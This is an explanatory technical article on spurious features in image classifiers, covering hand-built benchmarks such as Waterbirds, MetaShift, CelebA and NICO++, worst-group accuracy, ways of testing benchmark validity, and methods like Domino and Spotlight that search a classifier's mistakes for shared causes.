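# Automatic discovery of spurious features in image datasets, compared with hand-built benchmarks

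## What a spurious feature is and what it means to discover one

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and sometimes it learns something other than what the labels name. ImageNet, a dataset used in much computer vision research, has 1,000 classes, including "hummingbird", with roughly 1,300 training photographs each. About 15% of the hummingbird photographs show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different ImageNet classifiers all label "hummingbird".

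A spurious feature is something that tends to accompany a class without being part of it, and that a classifier uses to predict the class. In photos of birds, a feeder can be a spurious feature, while the beak is a core feature because it belongs to the bird. Researchers can study spurious features by building a benchmark. They choose one feature in advance, label every image for it, and measure how well a classifier performs when the feature and the class don't occur together. The usual example is Waterbirds, which shows water birds and land birds on both water and land backgrounds. Researchers can also use a discovery method, which searches a dataset or a trained network for spurious features without having labels for them. This can find features that nobody thought to test for, such as the feeder, whereas a benchmark only tests for a feature that somebody has already thought of.

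### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

Neuhaus and colleagues write Cₖ for the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and S for the set of all images that contain some feature s. In the running example, Cₖ holds every picture with a hummingbird and S every picture with a feeder. The feature is correlated with the class when some images lie in both sets (Cₖ ∩ S is not empty) and some lie in S but outside Cₖ (S ∖ Cₖ is not empty). A hummingbird's beak fails the second condition, since any picture that shows one also shows a hummingbird. On their own, these conditions are very weak. A single photograph of a hummingbird next to a bicycle would make bicycles a correlated feature. The definition therefore depends on a requirement stated only in words, that the feature occurs frequently with the object. Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a proper definition is difficult.

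A feature that is correlated with a class in the images becomes spurious when a classifier uses it as evidence for that class. It becomes harmful when the feature alone is enough for the classifier to predict the class, even though the object is absent. Many spurious features are harmless in this sense. For example, a network might be slightly more confident of "hummingbird" when a feeder is in view but still classify an empty feeder correctly. People use context in much the same way.

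Spurious features cause harm in two ways. One is a *spurious class extension*, in which the classifier predicts class k on all of Cₖ ∪ S, including images without the object. For example, it labels empty feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. This need not lower accuracy on an ordinary test set, because none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is for feeders, so the test images rarely show a feeder alone. The failure can therefore go unnoticed until someone deploys the classifier.

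In a *spurious shared feature*, two classes, k and l, both occur with s, but s is more common in the training images of k. The classifier then assigns images of l that contain s (Cₗ ∩ S) to k. For example, jets of water appear in ImageNet's pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and many fountains with a jet are classified as "fireboat". This kind of spurious feature does lower ordinary test accuracy, because the test set includes fountains. One feature can cause both kinds of error. Some photographs of bees on a feeder are also classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to the flower-like parts of hummingbird feeders, since both bees and hummingbirds appear with flowers.

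### How a feeder gets into the score

The last steps of a classifier's computation are simple enough to write down. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers, an embedding. The final such list before the class scores is the penultimate layer, written φ(x); in ResNet-50, a widely used network, it has 2,048 entries. Each class k has its own weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and its score, or logit, is

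fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ.

The model predicts the class with the highest logit. Each product wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) is the contribution of feature j to the logit of class k. If an entry of φ(x) is large whenever a feeder is in view, and its weight for "hummingbird" is large and positive, even an empty feeder raises the hummingbird logit. Several discovery methods start from these products.

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) adjusts the weights to minimise the average error over all training images. The model therefore learns to use any feature that lowers this average, whether it is a beak or a feeder. The few images that show the feature without the class, or the class without the feature, have little effect on the average.

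A model can also learn spurious features faster than core ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) trains a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, separates the birds from their backgrounds by hand, and tracks the logits that each part produces. The background logits settle much faster than the bird logits. The paper also derives this order in a simplified model of the data, whenever the spurious feature is sufficiently stronger than the core one.

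### What the dataset contains and what the network has learned

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of spurious correlation that are often conflated. A dataset's spurious correlations are concepts that are independent of the class but whose presence in the samples greatly affects the distribution of labels. A classifier's learned spurious correlations are concepts that are causally unrelated to the class but whose presence in the input significantly changes the classifier's output probabilities. Counting images is enough to find the first kind, while finding the second requires running the network or inspecting its internals.

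A network may not use every correlation in its training data. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a training set of simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, so a count of the training images would have ranked all four equally. They then tested the trained networks on images that mixed the attributes, so that each answer showed which attribute the network was using. All three types of network almost always followed colour. When the right answer was defined by shape, scale or orientation instead, two of them scored 33%, the score expected with three classes if a network relies only on colour. The third, a small ResNet, also picked up some scale, shape and orientation. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to simplicity, because far more settings of a network's weights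 implement a simple rule than a complicated one.

Drawn shapes are an artificial case, but something similar happens with photographs. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to train classifiers to tell blond hair from other hair. Women appear in 95% of its pictures of blond people, according to a figure cited by Bell and Wang (2024) in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Păduraru and colleagues searched a classifier trained on these faces and found that "man" pulled it towards "not blond", while feminine features did not pull it either way, probably because CelebA also contains many women who are not blond. Similarly, *ConceptScope* (2025) audits large image collections and lists associations in them, such as mannequins with the class "necklace", but these associations do not show whether a given network uses mannequins to recognise necklaces.

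Conversely, a network can rely on a feature that has no correlation with the label in the data at hand. Developers build most practical classifiers by training a network on a large source dataset, then adapting it, or fine-tuning it, on a smaller target dataset. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on photographs with no people. The classifier was still highly sensitive to people, and inspecting the fine-tuning images could not have revealed why.

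A linear classifier shows how this is possible. For a training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the gradient of the usual (logistic) loss is (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ, where σ turns a score into a probability, so every update is a multiple of some training image. If there are fewer images than dimensions, some directions are at right angles to all the images, and the weights along those directions keep the values learned from the source dataset. If "there is a person in the picture" is such a direction, fine-tuning on pictures without people doesn't change the weight along it.

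How hard it is to remove an inherited bias depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) confirms that fine-tuned models inherit biases, but shows that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them. The results of Salman and colleagues partly agree. They planted a yellow square in the source images of dogs, then scattered the same square at random over the target images. This removed the model's reliance on the square when fine-tuning could change the whole network, but not fully when it could change only the last layer.

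In practice, we can still infer a good deal about a network from its dataset. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet, measuring how much accuracy on each class fell when its usual spurious features were missing. These drops varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and the average correlation between two models' drops was 0.69. The paper concludes that training data matters far more than training method. That seems right as a tendency, but a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variance unexplained, so the training set alone is not enough to determine how a particular network behaves.

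### The discovery task

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) states the task in a form that fits much of the field. The inputs are a frozen, trained classifier and a set of images with class labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The images have no labels for backgrounds, accompanying objects or any other attribute. They may come from a held-out part of the original dataset, from deployment (with fresh labels) or from a deliberate stress test. The output for each class is a ranked list of features that the classifier plausibly uses but that do not define the class. These features are only candidates until somebody confirms them.

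A candidate spurious feature can take several forms. Vitry and colleagues return directions in feature space, which are fixed weightings of the entries of φ(x). The images that score highest along a direction usually have something visible in common. Wang and colleagues return sorted images. For the class "otter", animals in rippling water are at one end and animals on land are at the other. An advantage of directions is that an engineer can suppress them in the running classifier. Sorted images are easier to judge, but the user has to work out what changes from one end to the other and name it.

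Other methods return words, and most of these depend on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one embedding space. CLIP turns the phrase "bird feeder" and a photograph of a feeder into similar lists of numbers. Păduraru and colleagues train a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image embeddings. The weights wₖ for each class lie in the same space, so one can compare them directly with the embeddings of phrases. Such a method can only propose phrases that are already in its list.

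Many discovery methods look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, point out that a network may classify every image correctly because of the background, which leaves no mistakes to search. *CUBIC* (2025) is one of several methods that need neither mistakes nor a prepared list of suspected features.

### Who decides what counts as spurious

A search procedure alone cannot settle whether a feature is spurious, because calling a feature spurious involves a judgement about what the classifier ought to use. Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with it but are not part of it. By this definition, a fireboat's jet of water is spurious because it is not part of the boat. But fireboats are built to spray water, and a person on the quay would use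 the jet to tell one from a tug.

Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious". Only 12 papers used the statistical sense, a correlation that is not causal. In the others, researchers called a correlation spurious for one or more practical reasons: it fails to hold on new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), it does harm (80), or a human would not use it (53). One reason can apply without another. For example, the fireboat's jet fails on new data, as the fountains show, but a human would certainly use it.

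Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the list of classes. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a freshwater fish, which is labeled "tench". The angler counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has no class "angler". Similarly, Wang and colleagues treat flowers as core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly", and water as spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". By their count, 63.8% of the spurious features they found on ImageNet are core for some other class. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they equate a feature with a single entry of the penultimate layer. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that with 2,048 entries for 1,000 classes, one entry is sometimes shared by classes whose images look quite different.

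Someone therefore has to decide which features are spurious. Singla and Feizi showed each feature to five crowd workers and took the majority's answer, which labelled 160 of 1,160 features spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues had one machine-learning researcher mark 337 features as spurious, and a second labeller removed 15 of them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) instead used GPT-3.5, with a written test that counts a concept as spurious if it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through dataset bias without being causally related to the object's identity. Under that test, it is again arguable whether the fireboat's jet is spurious.

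*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) automated the decision differently. It generated images that strongly activate both a feature and its class, and called the feature spurious if the object filled too little of the picture. The results were compared with the crowd workers' labels on 90 ImageNet classes. Agreement was high, above 80% for animals, in classes where the workers had given all five features the same label. In classes with mixed labels it fell to about 50%, no better than random guessing, since half the features in those classes carried each label. Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, arguing that context the workers dismissed can matter alongside the object, but a fault in their own rule would produce the same low agreement.

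## How Waterbirds, MetaShift and similar benchmarks are built and what they measure

Benchmark designers decide which feature counts as spurious before anyone trains a network. They label this feature, called the annotated attribute, and arrange the images so that it accompanies the class more reliably in training than in testing. Datasets differ considerably in how they do this, which affects what a score means.

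### Building Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled Waterbirds from two existing collections. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has photographs of birds, each with a species label and a mask that marks the bird's pixels. Places has photographs of scenery. The construction has four steps:

1. They sort the species into two classes. Seabirds (gulls, pelicans, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes and others) become "waterbird", and all remaining species become "landbird".
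2. They use the mask to cut each bird out of its photograph.
3. They paste the bird onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds go on water and 95% of landbirds go on land.
4. They keep CUB's own division into training and test images, and set aside a random fifth of the training images for validation. In the validation and test sets, they split each class equally between the two backgrounds.

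Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) lists the group sizes. The last column below shows how a classifier that used only the background would perform on each group.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 0% |
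| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 100% |

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups. If they had kept the 95% correlation there, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would be on land, instead of 642. An accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when measured on 64 images and about 2 points when measured on 642.

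### Average and worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For a classifier f, with classes y and attribute values a,

WGA(f) = min over all pairs (y, a) of P(f(x) = y | y, a).

Worst-group accuracy is useful because, unlike average accuracy, it does not depend on the proportion of images in each group. The background-only classifier gets (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0% right on images with the training set's group proportions, but (2,255 + 642) / 5,794 = 50.0% right on the balanced test set. Its worst-group accuracy is 0% in both cases.

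Papers calculate average accuracy differently. Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, so the background-only classifier would average 95.0%. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) average over all test images, so the same classifier would average 50.0%. They tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and released the code as SubpopBench.

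Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ordinary training. The model classified nearly every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test set, only slightly above the background-only classifier. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, so it had learned something about birds but still relied heavily on the background. It also correctly classified the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, probably by memorising them rather than learning a rule that works on new images.

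This baseline depends heavily on the training settings. With the same network and ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after a single pass through the data, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 63.7% after a search over such settings. Yang and colleagues got 69.1%. The measured benefit of a repair method therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It beat ordinary training by 79 points in the single-pass setting but by 28 after the search.

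Worst-group accuracy also does not measure precision. It reflects how many of the waterbirds on land a classifier recognises, but not how many of the birds it labels "waterbird" are waterbirds. A classifier can raise its accuracy on a rare group by assigning that group's label more often. Yang and colleagues found that, on the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class, which they consider alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

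### MetaShift: several tests under one name

Pasting gives full control over the images in Waterbirds but makes them artificial. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) instead uses ordinary photographs from Visual Genome, an existing collection in which annotators had tagged the objects in each image. The cleaned version it uses has 113,018 images. MetaShift reuses the existing tags as its attribute labels, so an object that an annotator failed to tag goes unrecorded.

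For each class, such as "cat", Liang and Zou take every tag in turn and collect the cat pictures that carry it, for example cats with a sink or cats with a fence. They drop very small sets (under about 25 images). One picture can carry many tags, so the sets overlap, and they measure the overlap of sets X and Y as

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|).

Suppose 40 pictures show a cat with a faucet, a larger number show a cat with a sink, and 30 show both. The overlap is the number of shared pictures divided by the size of the smaller set, or 30/40 = 0.75. Liang and Zou link sets that overlap enough, then use the links to compute a distance d between any two sets, which is small for contexts that tend to occur together. The result is 12,868 sets of images across 410 classes.

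MetaShift is therefore a stock of sets from which people can build tests. Several different cat-and-dog tests now go by its name:

| Version | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, shelf | Cats with sofas or beds; dogs in one of four pairs of contexts; 400 in all | 129 dogs with shelves |
| Wu and colleagues, shelf | Cats with sofas (231) or beds (380); dogs with benches (145) or bikes (367) | 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves |
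| Liang and Zou, indoor/outdoor | Mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs; 1,700 in all | 576, balanced |
| Yang and colleagues (SubpopBench), indoor/outdoor | Mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs; 2,276 in all, 196 in the smallest group | 874 |

The shelf tests measure how well a classifier handles images with a context absent from training. In Wu and colleagues' split, each training context appears with only one animal, so the training set has no counterexamples. A network could learn that indoor pictures show cats, and it would then misclassify many of the dogs with shelves. Because the test has only one context, the "worst group" is the animal that the classifier recognises less often.

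Liang and Zou made their shelf test harder in steps by changing the dogs in the training set. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got 84.4% of the test images right when the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds (d = 0.44 from the shelf pictures), but only 24.0% when they appeared with boats and surfboards (d = 1.43). A weakness of this version is that all the test images show dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 100%.

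The indoor/outdoor tests are closer to Waterbirds, because all four combinations of animal and setting occur in training. Liang and Zou varied the share of counterexamples (outdoor cats and indoor dogs) while keeping the training set the same size. As the share fell from 12% to 1%, worst-group accuracy with ordinary training fell from 71.5% to 56.2%.

A score on one version of MetaShift is a poor guide to scores on another. Ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 62.1% in Wu and colleagues' experiments and 82.1% in SubpopBench. Differences in training may explain part of this gap, but readers cannot tell which version was used when a column of results is labeled only "MetaShift".

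### CelebA and NICO++

CelebA's photographs already contained a correlation between blond hair and gender, so researchers only had to select it. The annotated attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Researchers can make more images of a small group for Waterbirds but not for CelebA, so Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's official test set. After ordinary training, their ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels come from outside annotators and reinforce views that could harm people who do not fit those labels.

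NICO++ is much larger. The SubpopBench version has 60 classes and six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. Yang and colleagues removed from the training set every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 images, so classifiers are tested on some combinations they were not trained on.

Yang and colleagues use "spurious correlation" only for an attribute that predicts the class in training but not in testing. They classify NICO++ as having three other problems instead: some contexts are rare, some classes are rare, and some combinations of class and context are missing from training. MetaShift's indoor/outdoor test has a spurious correlation and none of the other three problems. Waterbirds and CelebA have both a spurious correlation and unequal class sizes, and Waterbirds also has unequal attribute frequencies.

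NICO++ scores are also noisy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of up to 360 group accuracies, and the design allows 50 test images per group. Two methods in Yang and colleagues' results score 33.3% in all three runs. Accuracy on 50 images can only be a multiple of 2%, so the worst group in those runs must have had fewer than 50.

### What the makers decide and what they gain

The builder of such a test chooses the classes, the attribute to label, how strongly the two are correlated in training, and how many counterexamples to put in the test set. In Waterbirds, the classes are bird types and the attribute is the background. Bird type and background match in 95% of the training images, and counterexamples make up half of each class in the test set. Builders of CelebA-style tests have less freedom because the photographs determine the strength of the correlation and the number of counterexamples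 available.

In hand-built benchmarks, the spurious feature is known in advance. Waterbirds takes the bird from one photograph and the background from another, so the background is clearly not part of the bird, whereas people might disagree about whether a jet of water is part of a fireboat. Researchers can therefore use such datasets to check whether a discovery method finds the known feature. Because the images and groups are fixed, different teams can also compare scores if they use the same version and similar settings.

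Repair methods also use the group labels. Group DRO uses the group of every training image and puts more weight on groups with a high loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on images balanced across the groups.

These labels need not be exact. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. This gave group DRO 64 groups, none defined by gender. Its worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training. An approximate label for the spurious feature therefore produced most of the improvement, at least when it was as closely related to the real feature as lipstick is to gender.

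Many methods that train without attribute labels still use them to choose their settings. Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing rules for when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, relative to the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no attribute labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points.

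Each of these tests scores a classifier against a single labelled attribute, which is their main limitation. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another. A benchmark that labels only the first attribute would record this as an improvement.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Methods that do well on one of these benchmarks don't always do well on the others, which suggests that the benchmarks measure different abilities. Bell and colleagues compared methods' scores across benchmarks, using the worst-group accuracies in an appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second-worst on NICO++.

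It is unclear how much that reversal means. In Yang and colleagues' main results, where methods receive no attribute labels, DFR performs best on both datasets. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, the best method on Waterbirds is LISA, which blends pairs of training images, and the best on NICO++ is focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well.

Chance may explain some of this. In the appendix results, the methods' scores on NICO++ have a standard deviation of 5.8 points around a mean of 37.8%. At that accuracy, the sampling error for a single group of 50 images is about 7 points, although all methods are tested on the same images, which removes some of the noise. A method designed for spurious correlations might also be expected to do poorly on a dataset that lacks one.

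Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

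For the last requirement they need a way to say how similar two benchmarks are, and they compare them by how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task. They train the same network twice. One copy, M_ERM, gets ordinary training. The other, M_RW, gets a loss that weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which penalises it for relying on the attribute. With X_WG and Y_WG for the images and labels of the worst test group, the difficulty is

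K = log [ P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM) ].

K is close to zero when the two networks predict the worst group's labels equally well. It is large when the reweighted network does much better, which suggests that the attribute was misleading the ordinary network.

A more common measure is the mutual information between attribute and class, which measures how closely the two are associated in the data but does not measure how easily a network can learn either of them. For example, a network that receives only greyscale images cannot exploit colour, however well colour predicts the label. K reflects ease of learning because it depends on trained networks.

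Bell and colleagues tested K on altered copies of Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. K worked less well when they corrupted the attribute labels.

To score convergent validity, they take one benchmark and compute how strongly the methods' scores on it correlate with their scores on each of the others. They then plot these correlations against the differences in K and fit a line. The score is the slope with its sign reversed, so it is high when agreement drops quickly as the benchmarks become less alike. These are the results for five of the image benchmarks:

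| Benchmark | K | ERM failure (points) | Discriminative power (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift (indoor/outdoor) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which uses nine broad ImageNet classes to test whether models rely on backgrounds, meets none of the three requirements. However, it has no background labels, so SubpopBench uses its classes as groups. Its low scores may be due as much to the missing labels as to any lack of reliance on backgrounds.

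MetaShift narrowly passes. Its K of 0.18 means that reweighting the groups barely helps, and different methods' scores on it are almost as close together as on ImageNetBG. This is probably because its counterexamples are fairly common. The smallest group makes up 8.6% of its training images, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that spurious correlation is not what makes that dataset hard.

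Waterbirds does well in the comparison, but Citybirds may inflate its result. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which Bell and colleagues made to check their approach. Because the two datasets are nearly identical and have the same K, they will probably agree closely, which raises the convergent validity of both. Each slope is also estimated from only a handful of other benchmarks.

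Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners compute K for their own dataset and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest K. They tried this on eight datasets, and it gave the best or joint-best result on five. The gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.25%, compared with 58.65% for the method that did best on average over all benchmarks. On MetaShift, the chosen method reached 72.3%, while a simple resampling method reached 80.0%. Computing K also requires attribute labels, so this advice cannot help people who do not yet know which feature their classifier relies on.

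### How researchers use the benchmarks now

Some recent work uses Waterbirds as an example of a known change in the data. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) develops a statistical method for applying a model to a population whose group proportions differ from those in the source data. It uses the 4,795 training images as the source population and merges the validation and test images into a target population of 6,993.

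*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) looks for finer divisions than the four groups. It represents each class by several prototypes, or typical points, and examines the validation images closest to each. The images closest to one waterbird prototype show grebes, auklets, guillemots and terns, often on land backgrounds. Those closest to another show standing gulls on many backgrounds, which suggests that pose also divides the images.

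These benchmarks are still most often used to compare methods by worst-group accuracy. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) proposes cropping an image around the places that a small vision network attends to, then classifying the crops with a larger network. The paper tests this on Waterbirds, a MetaShift cat-and-dog task and three other datasets. One of the three is MetaShift Animals, a new addition to the tests named MetaShift, with eight classes whose training contexts never recur in testing.

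A stronger network can do well on Waterbirds without any repair. A simple linear classifier trained on the features of DINOv2, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.7% with the smallest network and 92.8% with the largest. Adding DFR to the largest network raised this to 96.4%, so the benchmark leaves little room to tell the best methods apart.

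Results also still differ between benchmarks. On the cat-and-dog task, DFR slightly lowered the largest network's score, from 76.8% to 74.2%. A version of CLIP that classified images by comparing them with the class names, with no training on the task, scored 88.8% on cats and dogs but only 46.9% on Waterbirds.

Rammohan and colleagues also found a weakness that the usual worst-group score on Waterbirds does not measure, because the four groups record only the type of bird and the background. iFAM, a rival method that learns where to look in an image, had a worst-group accuracy of about 96% on the full test set. When they tested it only on birds away from the centre, this score fell by 18.2 points, compared with 10.6 for their own method. They suspect that iFAM had learned to expect the bird in the middle.

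## Searching a classifier's mistakes for images that share a cause

Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, but a developer without them can still list the images that the classifier got wrong. If the classifier relies on a spurious feature, some of those images should look alike. For example, a classifier that uses water to recognise waterbirds will misclassify many waterbirds in forests, and a developer who searches its mistakes might find the forests even though nobody labelled them. The goal is to find a slice, which some papers call a blindspot. A slice is a set of images that share a describable property and on which the classifier does unusually badly.

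Most of the search methods follow the same recipe:

1. **Embed.** They turn every image in a labelled evaluation set into an embedding, so that images with similar content lie close together.
2. **Reduce.** They compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions, because clustering is usually easier there. Some methods skip this step.
3. **Cluster.** They group the images by content and by whether the classifier got them right.
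4. **Rank.** They sort the clusters so that the worst failures come first.
5. **Describe.** A person looks at the top clusters, or a program attaches words to them.

The clustering step has to find groups of images that have similar content and that the classifier often gets wrong. Clustering by content alone might sort bird photographs by species or pose, with a few mistakes in every cluster. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a random sample of misclassified images, by contrast, has a high error rate but may not fit any single description.

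### Domino

Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in *DOMINO* (2022), embeds photographs with CLIP and compresses long embeddings to 128 dimensions. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from a fixed number of overlapping clusters. Each cluster j has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For an image with embedding zᵢ, label yᵢ and prediction ŷᵢ, and with Sⱼ for membership of cluster j, Domino looks for the clusters that maximise

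Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cluster and adjusting the clusters to fit those estimates.

The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the content of the image. Raising it favours clusters with more mistakes, even if their images have less in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise users to lower it when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the slices contain too few errors. The value has to be well above 1, probably because the logarithm of P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a sum over 128 dimensions, while the label and the prediction contribute one term each. Without extra weight, the label and prediction would hardly affect the result. A simpler approach, adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number, often failed, and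 Eyuboglu and colleagues think the reason was the same.

Domino fits 25 clusters and starts each from a single kind of outcome, such as landbirds that the classifier labelled "waterbird". This helps to keep different kinds of mistake apart. It then ranks the clusters by the gap between their predictions and their labels,

Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|,

where p_c is the share of class c among the cluster's labels and p̂_c is its share among the predictions. The gap can miss errors that cancel out. If a cluster held ten waterbirds that the classifier called landbirds and ten landbirds that it called waterbirds, every prediction would be wrong, but both shares would be 50% and the gap would be zero. Starting each cluster from one kind of outcome makes such a mixture less likely.

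Domino describes a slice with a phrase chosen from a list. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by putting each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". They average the CLIP embeddings of the images in the slice, subtract the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and choose the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the chosen phrase for a slice of birds would probably be "a photo of bird". Subtracting the class average leaves what distinguishes these birds from other birds, such as a forest, which Domino can name if the word is on the list.

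### Spotlight, Barlow and PlaneSpot

Domino's mixture model took its inspiration from an earlier method that looks for one bad region at a time. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the classifier's own penultimate layer and place a soft-edged ball, the spotlight, in that space. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 at a distance set by τ. The method moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i. Without a further condition, the ball could shrink until it held only the single worst image, so the weights must add up to at least a chosen size S. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset, because they could see no common theme in much smaller spotlights and much larger ones took in too much. After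 finding one region, the method reduces the losses of the images inside it and searches again.

Spotlight's minimum size can be larger than a rare group. Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA's training images. If a developer ran Spotlight on that whole set with the 2% setting, every spotlight would have to include more than twice as many images as there are blond men.

Barlow, introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), describes a classifier's failures with a short list of rules. It uses features from a second network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. For each class, it selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the inspected classifier fails, then trains a decision tree, at most three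 questions deep, to predict the failures.

In one case, a ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's training images of purses. The tree grouped together the images with a low value of one feature. This group had an error rate of 41.8% and contained 64% of all the errors on purses. The images that activated the feature most strongly showed buckles, so the rule can be read as "the classifier does worse on purses without a buckle".

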